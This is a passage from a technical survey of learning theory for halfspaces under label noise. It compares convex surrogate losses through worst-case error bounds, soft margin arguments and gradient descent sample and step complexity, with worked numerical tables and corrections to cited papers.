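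- linear for the logistic loss, approaching ν/(8γ) for small γ;
- quadratic for the squared hinge loss, min{ν(1/γ − 1)²/128, 1/8};
- quadratic for strongly convex losses, whose curvature is at least some λ > 0 everywhere: min{λν(1/γ − 1)²/(64L), 1/16}, where L is the Lipschitz constant on [−1, 1];
- exponential for the exponential loss.

For the exponential loss, the paper states e^(1/γ), but its general inequality gives the smaller min{ν(e^((1/γ − 1)/4) − 1)/(2(e² − 1)), 1/8} (own calculation). Both reach the cap of 1/8 quickly as γ decreases.

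The table uses ν = 0.001 and γ = 0.01. The second column gives the best lower bound above for each loss, including the general one. The third gives the switching point β*, which is nearly the largest error on the three groups. The last gives an upper bound on the error, the smallest F(v)/ℓ(0) over all lengths V, which holds if the best halfspace is homogeneous. The last two columns were calculated for this report.

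| Loss | Worst-case error at least | Switching point β* | Worst-case error at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any convex loss | 0.0505 | – | – |
| Hinge | 0.0505 | 0.0505 | 0.101 |
| Logistic | 0.0505 | 0.101 | 0.47 |
| Squared hinge | 0.077 | 0.46 | 0.93 |
| Exponential | 0.125 | 0.49 | 0.99 |

The published bounds understate the differences between the losses. The squared-hinge bound exceeds the general bound only when 1/γ is above about 67, the exponential bound exceeds it only when 1/γ is above about 21, and the separate logistic bound never does. In the example with three groups, the losses already differ at larger margins. With γ = 0.1 and ν = 0.01, the hinge minimiser mislabels a middle group of up to 5.5%, and the squared-hinge minimiser mislabels one of up to 24% (own calculation).

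The logistic loss is harder to classify. With β = 0.1 in the setting of the table, the hinge minimiser finds the good halfspace, but the logistic minimiser has an error of 10.1%. The upper bounds also differ by more than a factor of four, because the logistic loss never reaches zero and the comparator must be longer to compensate (own calculation). Ben-David and colleagues still group it with the hinge loss, since both grow linearly on misclassified inputs.

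*Linear-Core Surrogates* ranks losses by a different criterion, the rate at which excess surrogate risk turns into excess error. This moves the logistic loss from the better group to the worse one, because it has the same square-root rate as the squared hinge and exponential losses. The paper's proposed replacement has a slope of −1 between −1 and 1 and smooth tails outside. Which of the three groups it belongs to depends on its left tail. If that tail follows the exponential loss, the slope ratio is again unlimited. The one-sided version is linear for all z ≤ 1 and has the same β* as the hinge loss (own calculation), so a loss can be smooth and still do as well as the hinge loss on this example.

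### Bounded noise with a margin

In the three-group example, every label in the far group is wrong. Bounded noise, also called Massart noise, is a milder model that rules this out. A halfspace produces the labels, and each label then flips with a probability that may depend on the input but never exceeds some η < 1/2 (here a noise rate, not a step size). The correct label is therefore the more likely one at every input.

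Diakonikolas, Gouleakis and Tzamos (2019), in *Distribution-Independent PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Massart Noise*, show that the factor 1/γ survives even if, in addition, every input lies at least γ from the true boundary. For every decreasing convex loss, they construct a distribution on two inputs in the unit disc for which the minimiser among weights of length at most 1 has error at least

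min{η/(8γ), 1/2}.

One case of the proof gives η/(η + 8γ), which can be smaller, but by at most a factor of two. The margin error is at most η in this model, so minimizing the hinge loss gives error at most (1 + 1/γ)η. The worst-case error is therefore of order η/γ (own calculation).

The construction depends on how quickly the loss flattens. If, for some z, the loss is much steeper at −z than at z, the two inputs are (z, −γ) with label −1 and (z, √(1 − z²)) with label +1 and noise η. Each input's effect on the second coordinate of the gradient scales with the size of its own second coordinate, which is only γ for the first input but √(1 − z²) for the second. The first input can therefore have probability of order η/γ before it outweighs the flipped labels on the second, and the trained halfspace misclassifies it. If there is no such z, the loss still has a considerable slope on correctly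 classified inputs. The construction then needs no noise, because a correctly classified input with a large second coordinate can outweigh a misclassified one near the boundary.

The limit on the weights does not explain this noise-free case. Allowing lengths up to V is the same as keeping the limit at 1 and replacing ℓ(z) with ℓ(Vz), which is another convex loss that the theorem covers (own calculation).

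One remedy is to use the trained halfspace's predictions only where |w·x| exceeds a cutoff T. Diakonikolas and colleagues use this idea in an algorithm that minimises a convex loss, finds a region beyond a cutoff where the error is at most η + ε, and repeats the procedure on the remaining inputs. The algorithm outputs a list of halfspaces instead of a single one, with total error at most η + ε.

Cutoffs thus reduce the error from order η/γ to order η, but no lower, even when OPT is far below η. For every decreasing convex loss, Diakonikolas and colleagues find a distribution with a margin on which the minimiser's error is of order η beyond every cutoff. Both inputs lie at the same distance from the trained boundary, so a cutoff keeps both or discards both.

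*A Near-optimal Algorithm for Learning Margin Halfspaces with Massart Noise* (2025) also reaches η + ε, with a nearly optimal number of examples, by changing the convex loss as the algorithm runs. The algorithm starts from a loss whose expected value at x is (e(x) − λ)|w·x|, where e(x) is the probability of a mistake at x and λ is a constant near η. Dividing this loss by |w·x| would give the zero-one loss minus a constant, but the result would not be convex in w. The algorithm instead uses a separate vector v to weight the examples, so each loss in the sequence is convex in w.

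### Why the ranking can fail on a given data set

The squared loss and the hinge loss have their worst cases on different distributions. Comparing these worst cases does not determine which loss performs better on a particular distribution, and sometimes the loss with the better worst case performs worse.

*Noise Tolerance under Risk Minimization* (2011) gives an example with inputs 5, 10 and 11 and labels −1, −1 and +1, each of which flips with probability 0.3. The hinge minimiser gives the three inputs scores of −1, 0.67 and 1. It mislabels the input 10, so its error is 0.43, compared with an OPT of 0.3. The squared-loss minimiser has an error of 0.3. Uniform flips multiply the average label at every input by 0.4, so they shrink this minimiser's scores without changing its predictions, and without noise it classifies all three inputs correctly (own calculation). The margin bounds are uninformative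 here, because a margin error of 0.3 or more makes them exceed 1.

The hinge loss can also fail without extreme points. *Efficient Learning of Linear Separators under Bounded Noise* (2015) proves that, for every scaling of the hinge loss and every noise bound, there is a distribution on which the minimiser's error exceeds the best possible error by a constant, however large the sample.

The squared loss ranks first for Gaussian mixtures, where each class is a Gaussian cloud around its own mean, though it ranked near the bottom before. *Sharp Asymptotics and Optimal Performance for Inference in Binary Models* (2020) finds that it is optimal for these mixtures. The squared loss also achieves at least 99.7% of the optimal performance on data from a logistic model and at least 98.0% on data from a probit model.

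Mai and Liao (2024), in *The Breakdown of Gaussian Universality in Classification of High-dimensional Linear Factor Mixtures*, show how much this depends on the Gaussian assumption. They let the number of samples and the dimension grow in proportion and allow the features that carry the class signal to be non-Gaussian. A classifier trained with the squared loss then depends on the data only through the class means and covariances. In an experiment with 800 samples in 200 dimensions, the logistic loss did no better than the squared loss on a Gaussian mixture. When Mai and Liao replaced the Gaussian noise in one informative feature with random signs, keeping the means and covariances the same, the logistic loss did better, even with the best regularisation for each.

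*Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification* (2026) adds label flips to a Gaussian mixture, so that the logistic model no longer fits. If the eigenvalues of the covariance decay fast enough, early-stopped gradient descent on the logistic loss still attains the best possible rate. Calibration bounds are too weak to show this, so the proof uses a different technique.

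All these results assume a model for the labels. Talwar (2020), in *On the Error Resistance of Hinge Loss Minimization*, instead lets an adversary choose which labels to flip, but assumes that each class in the clean data is a mixture of a few isotropic log-concave distributions, rescaled to the unit ball, with a margin of order (log d)/√d. The hinge minimiser then tolerates a constant fraction of flipped labels, and its error on the clean distribution falls like a power of 1/d. The bound (1 + 1/γ)ν is useless here because 1/γ grows with d while ν stays constant.

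The difference comes from two properties of the data. In every direction w, almost every clean input must have a fraction ρ of the others at nearly the same value of y(w·x). The flipped inputs must also not line up. With n examples in total, twice the length of the sum of yx over any subset of the flipped inputs must stay below roughly ργn. In high dimensions, the flipped inputs point in many directions and largely cancel, which shortens the sum by a factor of about √d. In the three-group example, they are all at one point, so nothing cancels. In that example ρ is about β, so Talwar's condition requires β to exceed a constant times ν/γ, which matches the hinge loss's switching point up to a constant (own calculation).

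Talwar's theorem covers losses that have bounded slope and are flat beyond z = 1, such as the hinge loss and a truncated logistic loss. It does not cover the squared hinge and exponential losses because their slopes are unbounded.

An adversary who can also move the inputs can align them, which reduces the corrupted fraction that Talwar's guarantee tolerates to order γ. *Efficient PAC Learning of Halfspaces with Constant Malicious Noise Rate* (Shen, 2024) restores tolerance to a constant fraction by weighting the examples to limit the influence of corrupted ones on the gradient. *Efficient and Noise-Tolerant PAC Learning of Multiclass Linear Classifiers* (2026) extends constant noise tolerance to three or more classes, again assuming both a large margin and log-concave data.

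## From surrogate risk to classification error: the soft margin bound

The hinge bound (1 + 1/γ)ν multiplies the entire margin error by 1/γ, although only misclassified inputs can have a loss near 1/γ. A correctly classified input has a loss of at most ℓ(0). Frei and colleagues treat the two groups separately, so the factor 1/γ multiplies only OPT. The resulting bound is useful for spread-out data, where (1 + 1/γ)ν can exceed 1 for every γ.

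### The soft margin function

Suppose the best halfspace is homogeneous, and let u be its unit vector, so that |u·x| is the distance of x from its boundary. A soft margin function φ is any function with

Pr(|u·x| ≤ γ) ≤ φ(γ) for every γ between 0 and 1.

The function φ depends only on u and the marginal, so the labels affect it only through u. The margin error at γ is at most OPT + φ(γ). If several halfspaces attain OPT, each has its own φ, and the bound below holds for each one.

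The condition appeared in slightly earlier work. Foster, Sekhari and Sridharan (2018), in *Uniform Convergence of Gradients for Non-Convex Learning and Optimization*, divide |u·x| by the length of x, so their version concerns the angle between an input and the boundary. They use it to show that the gradient of the perceptron loss on a sample stays close to the gradient on the full distribution in any dimension, a result that fails without such a condition. Balcan and Zhang (2017), in *Sample and Computationally Efficient Learning Algorithms under S-Concave Distributions*, study the same quantity as Frei and colleagues but call it the "probability of a band".

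Some marginals have a simple φ:

- With a hard margin, every input lies at least γ̄ from the boundary, so φ(γ) = 0 for γ < γ̄.
- If the density of u·x is at most K, then φ(γ) = 2Kγ.
- For isotropic log-concave marginals K = 1 works in every direction, which gives φ(γ) = 2γ. For the standard Gaussian K is 1/√(2π), and φ(γ) is about 0.8γ (own calculation).
- For isotropic s-concave marginals, a wider family that includes some heavy-tailed distributions, Balcan and Zhang show that the band has probability of order γ for small γ. The constants depend on s and on the dimension.

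The hard-margin condition is |u·x| ≥ γ̄. Frei and colleagues state it correctly in their corollary but omit the absolute value in their example and their summary of results. Without the absolute value, the condition would put every input on the same side of the boundary.

### Splitting the comparator's surrogate risk

Let v = Vu be the comparator, let all inputs have length at most B_X, and let ℓ be decreasing and L-Lipschitz with ℓ(0) ≤ 1. Each input falls into one of three groups:

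- **Misclassified by u.** These inputs have probability OPT. Their z = y(v·x) is at least −V·B_X, so their loss is at most ℓ(0) + L·V·B_X.
- **Correct and within γ of the boundary.** These have probability at most φ(γ). Their z is at least zero, so their loss is at most ℓ(0).
- **Correct and further than γ from the boundary.** These may make up nearly the whole distribution, but their z exceeds Vγ, so their loss is at most ℓ(Vγ).

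Adding the contributions and rounding ℓ(0) up to 1 gives

F(v) ≤ (1 + L·V·B_X)·OPT + φ(γ) + ℓ(Vγ).

The surrogate minimiser ŵ has F(ŵ) ≤ F(v), and Markov's inequality gives err(ŵ) ≤ F(ŵ)/ℓ(0). Therefore

err(ŵ) ≤ (1/ℓ(0))·[(1 + L·V·B_X)·OPT + φ(γ) + ℓ(Vγ)].

The proof uses the labels only through OPT, so the bound holds even if an adversary chooses where the mistakes fall. Gradient descent on a finite sample adds optimisation and sampling error, and both grow with V.

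Rounding ℓ(0) up to 1 costs something for the logistic loss, because it multiplies OPT and φ(γ) by 1/log 2 ≈ 1.44. Without the rounding, the bound is

err(ŵ) ≤ OPT + φ(γ) + [L·V·B_X·OPT + ℓ(Vγ)]/ℓ(0).

In this form, multiplying the loss by a constant changes nothing, as it should (own calculation).

### Choosing V and γ

Training uses neither V nor γ, so the bound holds for all their values at once, and we can choose the pair that makes it smallest. Increasing the comparator's length V lowers the loss on correctly classified inputs farther than γ from the decision boundary but raises it on misclassified ones. With a smaller γ, fewer inputs lie within γ of the boundary, but V must be larger to make ℓ(Vγ) small.

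Frei and colleagues fix a target ε₂ for ℓ(Vγ) and set V = ℓ⁻¹(ε₂)/γ, where ℓ⁻¹(ε₂) is the smallest z at which the loss is at most ε₂. The bound becomes

err(ŵ) ≤ (1/ℓ(0))·[(1 + L·B_X·ℓ⁻¹(ε₂)/γ)·OPT + φ(γ) + ε₂].

For the hinge loss ℓ(0) = L = 1, and the loss reaches zero at z = 1, so ε₂ can be zero. What remains is

err(ŵ) ≤ (1 + B_X/γ)·OPT + φ(γ).

The logistic loss never reaches zero. With ε₂ = OPT, ℓ⁻¹(ε₂) is at most log(1/OPT), so the factor multiplying OPT grows at most logarithmically in 1/OPT. If the loss falls only like 1/z^q, ℓ⁻¹(ε₂) is of order (1/ε₂)^(1/q), and the factor grows as a power of 1/OPT.

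The Lipschitz constant matters even more. Without one, the loss on a misclassified input can be as large as ℓ(−V·B_X), and V has to be at least of order 1/γ. For the squared hinge loss, the bound is then (1 + B_X/γ)²·OPT + φ(γ). For the exponential loss, the misclassified inputs contribute up to e^(V·B_X)·OPT = ε₂^(−B_X/γ)·OPT. With B_X = 1, γ = 0.1 and a modest target of ε₂ = 0.1, OPT is multiplied by ten billion (own calculation). This growth in 1/γ is unavoidable in the worst case, since the lower bounds of Ben-David and colleagues are also quadratic for the squared hinge loss and exponential for the exponential loss.

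The factor V in front of OPT comes from convexity. Frei and colleagues point out that a bounded loss would avoid it, since one could let V grow without limit and then shrink γ, leaving only a constant times OPT if φ(γ) tends to zero. But a convex function bounded on the whole line is constant. A nonconstant decreasing convex loss must grow at least linearly toward −∞, and Lipschitz losses such as the hinge and logistic grow no faster than that.

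### Hard margins, thin bands and bounded densities

With a hard margin γ̄ the band is empty, and the hinge loss gives

err(ŵ) ≤ (1 + B_X/γ̄)·OPT.

This is the earlier bound (1 + 1/γ)ν again, because ν equals OPT when no input lies inside the margin. For the logistic loss Frei and colleagues obtain

err(ŵ) ≤ (1/log 2)·[OPT + 2(B_X/γ̄)·OPT·log(2/OPT)],

which is Õ(OPT/γ̄). The lower bound for bounded noise with a margin shows that the factor 1/γ̄ has to be there. The logarithm is expensive at realistic values. With OPT = 0.001, γ̄ = 0.1 and B_X = 1, the hinge bound is 0.011 and the logistic bound 0.22. Choosing V to minimise the unrounded form lowers the logistic figure to 0.082 (own calculation).

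Suppose instead that φ(γ) = C₀γ^p for some p > 0. The hinge bound is then OPT + B_X·OPT/γ + C₀γ^p. The terms containing γ are equal when γ^(1+p) = B_X·OPT/C₀, and this choice gives

err(ŵ) ≤ OPT + 2·C₀^(1/(1+p))·(B_X·OPT)^(p/(1+p))

(own calculation). Frei and colleagues use the simpler γ = OPT^(1/(1+p)) and obtain Õ((C₀ + B_X)·OPT^(p/(1+p))) for the logistic loss.

The exponent p describes how the density of u·x behaves close to the boundary. The last column sets all constants to one (own calculation).

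| p | Density at distance t from the boundary | Order of the bound | Value at OPT = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | grows like 1/√t as t shrinks | OPT^(1/3) | 0.22 |
| 1 | bounded | OPT^(1/2) | 0.10 |
| 2 | falls to zero like t | OPT^(2/3) | 0.046 |
| 4 | falls to zero like t³ | OPT^(4/5) | 0.025 |

As p grows, the band empties out and the exponent approaches the 1 of the hard-margin case. As p approaches zero, the guarantee disappears.

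Frei and colleagues state this result correctly, but their proof contains a slip. Its last line gives the contribution of the band as C₀·OPT^(1/(1+p)), but γ^p is OPT^(p/(1+p)). The exponents agree at p = 1. At p = 2, the printed line gives OPT^(1/3) instead of the correct order, OPT^(2/3).

The case p = 1 covers every marginal for which u·x has a bounded density near zero. With density at most K, the hinge bound is

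err(ŵ) ≤ OPT + 2√(2K·B_X·OPT)

The logistic bound is Õ(√OPT). For isotropic log-concave marginals, this argument cannot give a bound better than order √OPT. Balcan and Zhang show that the band also has probability at least a constant times γ under these marginals, so OPT/γ plus the probability of the band is at least of order √OPT for every γ. For the logistic loss, Ji and colleagues show that √OPT is the true order on some well-behaved marginals, though not on all. Other algorithms reach O(OPT) + ε when the inputs are Gaussian, and according to *Proper Agnostic Learning of Functions of Halfspaces under Gaussian Marginals* (2026), the best of them also output a halfspace.

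### The hinge loss on the unit disk

Let the inputs be uniform on the unit disk in the plane, so that B_X = 1. A chord at distance t from the centre has length 2√(1 − t²), and the disk has area π. The density of u·x at t is therefore (2/π)√(1 − t²), which is at most 2/π, and φ(γ) = 4γ/π. The hinge bound is

err(ŵ) ≤ OPT + OPT/γ + 4γ/π,

and it is smallest at γ = √(π·OPT/4), where it equals

OPT + 2√(4·OPT/π).

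At OPT = 0.01, the best γ is 0.089, the comparator has length 11.3 and the bound is about 0.24. Roughly half of the bound comes from the misclassified inputs and half from the band. At OPT = 0.0001, the comparator is ten times longer and the bound is 0.023. OPT falls by a factor of a hundred but the bound falls only by a factor of ten, so the bound grows from 24 times OPT to 227 times OPT. It is better than random guessing only when OPT is below about 4%. By comparison, the margin bound (1 + 1/γ)ν is above 1.27 on the disk for every γ, even as OPT goes to zero (own calculation).

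### Integrating over the distance

The split is crude in two places. It charges every input in the band as if it lay on the boundary, and every correct input outside the band as if it lay exactly at distance γ. Ji and colleagues avoid both by integrating the loss over the distance. For the logistic loss ℓ(−z) − ℓ(z) = z, so the comparator's risk is exactly

F(v) = E[ℓ(V|u·x|)] + V·E[|u·x|; u wrong],

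where the last expectation counts only the inputs that u misclassifies. The expectation of ℓ(V|u·x|) is the risk that the comparator would have if all its labels were correct. On a well-behaved marginal it is at most 12U/V, with U the constant from the definition of such marginals. The other part is at most V·B_X·OPT. The best V then gives F(v) ≤ √(50·U·B_X·OPT), a square root without any logarithm.

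The same calculation works for other losses. If the density of u·x is at most K, then E[ℓ(V|u·x|)] is at most (2K/V) times the area under ℓ to the right of zero. That area is 1/2 for the hinge loss, π²/12 for the logistic loss, 1/3 for the squared hinge loss and 1 for the exponential loss. It is also finite for a Lipschitz loss with a tail like 1/z², so such a loss also gives order √OPT, whereas splitting at γ would give only OPT^(2/5). The weaker bound for heavy-tailed losses is therefore partly an artefact of the split (own calculation).

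The table compares the two methods on the unit disk, with V and γ chosen to minimize each bound (own calculation).

| Loss | Split, OPT = 0.01 | Split, OPT = 0.0001 | Integrated, OPT = 0.01 | Integrated, OPT = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | 0.24 | 0.023 | 0.17 | 0.016 |
| Logistic | 0.55 | 0.070 | 0.30 | 0.030 |
| Squared hinge | 0.53 | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.052 |
| Exponential | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.25 |

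At OPT = 0.01, the bounds for the logistic and squared hinge losses are nearly equal under both methods. They separate as OPT shrinks, because the squared-hinge bound is of order OPT^(1/3). The bound for the exponential loss decreases only as 1/log(1/OPT).

### Unbounded inputs

Gaussian inputs have no maximum length, and their typical length is √d. The argument needs a bound on the length only to limit |u·x| on the misclassified inputs, so a limit on the tail of u·x will do instead. Suppose the marginal is sub-exponential with α₁ = 1, which means that Pr(|u·x| ≥ t) is at most e^(−t/α₂). The adversary does the most damage by flipping the labels furthest from the boundary. The probability that an input is misclassified and lies further than t from the boundary is at most OPT, and also at most e^(−t/α₂). Integrating the smaller of the two over all t gives

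E[|u·x|; u wrong] ≤ α₂·OPT·(1 + log(1/OPT)).

So α₂(1 + log(1/OPT)) takes the place of B_X, and the price of unbounded inputs is one more logarithm. If the density of u·x is at most K, the hinge bound becomes

err(ŵ) ≤ OPT + 2√(2K·α₂·OPT·(1 + log(1/OPT)))

For the logistic loss, the tail of the loss also adds a logarithm to the split, giving a result of order √OPT·log(1/OPT). Ji and colleagues integrate and get √(OPT·log(1/OPT)).

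Frei and colleagues' lemma for this case mistakenly omits the factor L·V from one of the terms with α₂. Their corollary gives the constant as √(α₂/K), but the calculation leads to √(α₂·K). With the printed constant, the guarantee would improve as more inputs lie near the boundary.

### The uniform distribution on a sphere

Frei and colleagues warn that their approach is unlikely to work well when the inputs are uniform on the unit sphere in high dimension d. In this case B_X = 1, but a typical input lies only about 1/√d from any homogeneous boundary. The density of u·x at zero is about √(d/2π), so φ(γ) is at least of order γ√d, and the bound grows like d^(1/4)·√OPT. At OPT = 0.01, the hinge bound is 0.57 for d = 100 and above 1 for d = 1000 (own calculation).

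The bound depends on the dimension because the proof allows for misclassified inputs at distance B_X = 1 from the boundary, although almost no inputs are that far away. Rescaling the inputs removes this dependence. Multiplying every input by √d does not change which halfspace minimises the surrogate risk, since the weights shrink by the same factor. After rescaling, u·x is close to a standard normal variable in every high dimension, and the version of the bound for unbounded inputs applies with constants that do not depend on d. With the normal tail in place of the sub-exponential one, the hinge bound at OPT = 0.01 is 0.31 for every large d (own calculation).

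Even so, a simpler method has a much better guarantee on the sphere. Frei and colleagues cite a 2008 result by Kalai and co-authors showing that a variant of the Average algorithm has error of order OPT·√log(1/OPT) there, or about 0.02 at OPT = 0.01 if the constant is one. The soft margin argument does not apply to the squared loss, which the Average algorithm minimises here, because that loss is not decreasing.

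### A bound from the gradient

One can also use the soft margin function without comparing risks, by starting from the fact that the gradient of F is zero at the surrogate minimiser. Frei, Cao and Gu (2021) use the gradient in a similar way in *Provable Generalization of SGD-trained Neural Networks of Any Width*, and for a surrogate minimiser the argument takes only a few lines (own calculation).

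Write z = y(ŵ·x). The gradient has no component along u, so E[−ℓ′(z)·y(u·x)] = 0. The factor y(u·x) equals |u·x| where u is right and −|u·x| where u is wrong, and hence

E[−ℓ′(z)·|u·x|; u right] = E[−ℓ′(z)·|u·x|; u wrong] ≤ L·B_X·OPT.

Now take the inputs beyond γ that u classifies correctly and ŵ does not. On these, −ℓ′(z) is at least |ℓ′(0)|, because z ≤ 0 and a convex loss is steeper further to the left, and |u·x| is at least γ. Their probability is therefore at most L·B_X·OPT/(|ℓ′(0)|·γ). Any other mistake of ŵ is on an input that u also misclassifies or that lies within γ of the boundary. This gives

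err(ŵ) ≤ OPT + φ(γ) + (L/|ℓ′(0)|)·B_X·OPT/γ.

For the hinge loss, the ratio L/|ℓ′(0)| is 1 and the bound is unchanged. For the logistic loss, the ratio is 2 and the bound no longer contains a logarithm. In the hard-margin example with OPT = 0.001 and γ̄ = 0.1, the logistic bound drops from 0.082 to 0.021. On the unit disk with OPT = 0.01, the logistic bound is 0.33, or 0.24 if one accounts for each input's distance from the boundary instead of using a cutoff at γ.

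The ratio L/|ℓ′(0)| compares the steepest slope of the loss with its slope at the boundary. A similar slope ratio sets the switching point in the three-group example. The tail of the loss does not appear in this bound, but it affects the length of ŵ and therefore how much training it takes to reach ŵ.

The 2021 paper applies the idea to the iterates of stochastic gradient descent instead of the minimiser. As long as the average slope E[−ℓ′(z)] is large compared with the right-hand side of the soft margin bound, each step increases the component of the weights along u by at least a fixed amount in expectation, while the length of the weights grows only like the square root of the number of steps. The component cannot exceed the length, so some iterate must soon have a small average slope, and therefore a small error.

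This argument does not need the classifier to be linear. Frei and colleagues carry it out for networks with one hidden layer of leaky ReLU units, which pass positive values unchanged and multiply negative ones by a constant a between 0 and 1. For sub-exponential inputs with α₁ = 1 and losses such as the logistic, some iterate has expected error at most

(2/(a·|ℓ′(0)|))·[(1 + (α₂/γ)(1 + log(1/OPT)))·OPT + φ(γ)],

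where OPT is still the error of the best halfspace. The bound holds for any width and any initialisation, even though a wide enough network could fit arbitrary labels on the sample. If a = 1 the network is itself linear, so the result also covers a halfspace trained by stochastic gradient descent (own calculation).

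## Sample size, number of steps and the norm of the weights

The bounds so far apply to the minimiser of the surrogate loss. Running gradient descent for T steps on n examples adds a sampling error of order V/√n and an optimisation error of order V²/T, where V is the norm of the comparator's weight vector. Keeping these errors small therefore takes more examples and more steps when V is larger.

### The bound for a finite run

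Suppose that all inputs have length at most B_X, that ℓ is convex, L-Lipschitz and H-smooth with ℓ(0) ≤ 1, and that gradient descent starts at the origin with η ≤ 2/(5HB_X²). Frei and colleagues follow the squared distance from w_t to the comparator v. One step changes it by

‖w_t − v‖² − ‖w_(t+1) − v‖² = 2η∇F̂(w_t)·(w_t − v) − η²‖∇F̂(w_t)‖².

By convexity, the first term on the right is at least 2η[F̂(w_t) − F̂(v)]. By smoothness, the second is at most (5/4)η[F̂(w_t) − F̂(v)] as long as F̂(w_t) ≥ F̂(v). Each step therefore reduces the squared distance by at least ¾η[F̂(w_t) − F̂(v)]. The total reduction cannot exceed the initial V², so the average of F̂(w_t) − F̂(v) over T steps is at most 4V²/(3ηT). Since F̂ falls at every step, its last value is no greater than its average, and T = 4V²/(3ηε) steps bring F̂ within ε of F̂(v).

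The sampling error needs a bound that holds for all candidate weight vectors at once, because gradient descent chooses its vector after seeing the data. The Rademacher complexity of linear functions with weights of length at most R is at most R·B_X/√n, whatever the dimension, and an L-Lipschitz loss multiplies this by at most L. With R a constant multiple of V, Frei and colleagues obtain, with probability at least 1 − δ,

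F(w) ≤ F(v) + ε + 4L·B_X·V/√n + 8B_X·V·√(2 log(2/δ)/n)

for the last iterate w. Their Theorem 4.1 omits the ε, although the proof produces it.

The proof also has a gap. Once w_t does better than v on the sample, its distance from v can grow. Take a single example with x = 1 and y = +1, the logistic loss and v = 1. With η = 0.4 and ε = 0.05 the theorem prescribes 67 steps, after which w is about 3.2, more than twice as far from v as the origin is (own calculation). A fixed multiple of V then no longer limits the length of w. An inequality in Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, closes the gap. For η at most the inverse of the smoothness constant of F̂, every v and every t satisfy

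‖w_t − v‖²/(2ηt) + F̂(w_t) ≤ F̂(v) + ‖v‖²/(2ηt).

As long as F̂(w_t) is above F̂(v), w_t is no further from v than the origin is, so the norm of w_t is at most 2V. If gradient descent stops at the first step where F̂(w_t) reaches F̂(v), the norm of the final weights is at most 2V plus the length of the last step.

Substituting V = ℓ⁻¹(ε₂)/γ and the soft margin bound on F(v) gives the full guarantee:

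err(w) ≤ (1/ℓ(0))·[(1 + L·B_X·ℓ⁻¹(ε₂)/γ)·OPT + φ(γ) + ε₂ + ε + O(B_X·ℓ⁻¹(ε₂)/(γ√n))],

after T = (4/3)·[ℓ⁻¹(ε₂)]²/(ηεγ²) steps. Theorem 5.2 of Frei and colleagues prints the power of ℓ⁻¹(ε₂) in T as −2. It has to be +2, since T grows with V², and their proof for unbounded inputs has it right. With the printed sign, a loss with a heavier tail would need fewer steps.

### A worked example

For the logistic loss with B_X = 1, OPT = 0.01, γ = 0.1, η = 0.4, ε = δ = 0.05 and the choice ε₂ = OPT, the estimate ℓ⁻¹(ε₂) ≤ log(2/ε₂) = 5.3 gives V ≈ 53 and T ≈ 190,000. With the printed power of −2, T would be about 240. With the theorem's constants, n must be about 7 × 10⁸ for the two sampling terms to add up to 0.05 as well (own calculation).

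Even then, with a hard margin of 0.1, so that φ(γ) = 0, the theorem only guarantees an error of at most 94%. Most of the 700 million examples come from the term with log(2/δ), which allows for a loss of about 4V = 212 on a single example. Without that term, 18 million would be enough (own calculation). The theorem covers every marginal in the unit ball and every choice of labels, so its constants don't show how much data a real problem needs. How n and T grow with V and ε is more informative.

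The hinge loss is not smooth, so the number of steps grows like 1/ε² instead of 1/ε. Frei and colleagues mention this as the drawback of using it to remove the logarithm from their bounds. But the hinge comparator also has a smaller norm, V = 1/γ = 10. The standard subgradient bound gives V²B_X²/ε² = 40,000 steps, compared with 47,000 for the logistic loss at its largest permitted step size of 1.6 (own calculation). So the hinge loss needs no extra steps at this accuracy, but it does need more when ε is small.

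### Smoothing the hinge loss

A loss can also lie between the two. Mahdavi, Zhang and Jin (2014), in *Binary Excess Risk for Smooth Convex Surrogates*, study

ℓ(z) = (1/s)·log(1 + e^(s(1−z))),

which approaches the hinge loss as s grows. Its slope never exceeds 1 in absolute value, and its smoothness constant is s/4. A small s helps with optimisation: an accelerated form of gradient descent has an error of at most sV²/(k + 2)² after k steps. It also helps with sampling, where the error is of order sV²/n + √(F_min·sV²/n) for large sV, up to logarithms, with F_min the smallest surrogate risk in the class. But it weakens the link between surrogate risk and classification error. An excess surrogate risk of 0.01 allows an excess error of 0.010 for the hinge loss, 0.018 for s = 10 and 0.086 for s = 1 (own calculation).

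Mahdavi and colleagues state that an excess surrogate risk of a implies an excess error of at most a + a·log(1/a)/(1 + sa). This bound is too low for small s or very small a, because the proof uses a sufficient condition where it needs a necessary one. At s = 1 and a = 0.01 it gives 0.056, but the excess error can be 0.086. Their main conclusion, that a suitable s can give a rate better than 1/√n when the best classifier has a margin on nearly all the data, does not depend on the faulty step. For s ≥ 4 the excess error is at most the larger of 4a and e^(−s/2), so moderate smoothing worsens the bound by only a constant factor (own calculation).

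Mahdavi and colleagues assume a rich kernel class that contains the best possible classifier, so they have no mismatch. For halfspaces, smoothing also changes the comparator's norm. The table uses the values from the worked example, with the exact ℓ⁻¹(0.01) and the largest permitted step size for the smooth losses, and assumes a hard margin of 0.1 in the last column (own calculation).

| Loss | V | Steps T | Examples n | Guaranteed error |
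|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 46 | 35,000 | 5.6 × 10⁸ | 0.84 |
| Smoothed hinge, s = 10 | 12.3 | 25,000 | 4.0 × 10⁷ | 0.24 |
| Hinge | 10 | 40,000 | 2.6 × 10⁷ | 0.21 |

The smoothed hinge loss needs the fewest steps, and about 170 would be enough with acceleration. Sample size is therefore a more serious constraint than the number of steps in these bounds.

### Where more data stops helping

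The sampling term has the form c·V·B_X/√n, and misclassified inputs add L·V·B_X·OPT to the comparator's risk. Both grow in proportion to V, so for L = 1 a finite sample acts in the bound like an increase of OPT by c/√n. At δ = 0.05 the theorem's constants give c ≈ 25.7. For the hinge loss on the unit disk, the best V then gives

OPT + 2√((4/π)·(OPT + c/√n)),

leaving out the optimisation error (own calculation):

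| Examples n | Bound at OPT = 0.01 | Bound at OPT = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|
| 10⁶ | 0.44 | 0.36 |
| 10⁸ | 0.26 | 0.12 |
| 10¹⁰ | 0.24 | 0.043 |
| unlimited | 0.24 | 0.023 |

More data lowers the bound until c/√n is small compared with OPT. After that, the bound stays at its value for the surrogate minimiser. More steps cannot lower it below that value either, because they only reduce ε. When OPT is smaller, more data can lower the bound further, but this takes a comparator with a larger norm and hence a larger sample.

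On the distribution of Ji and colleagues, the logistic minimiser's error is of order √OPT, so the floor is not always an artefact of the proof.

### Faster rates in the sample size

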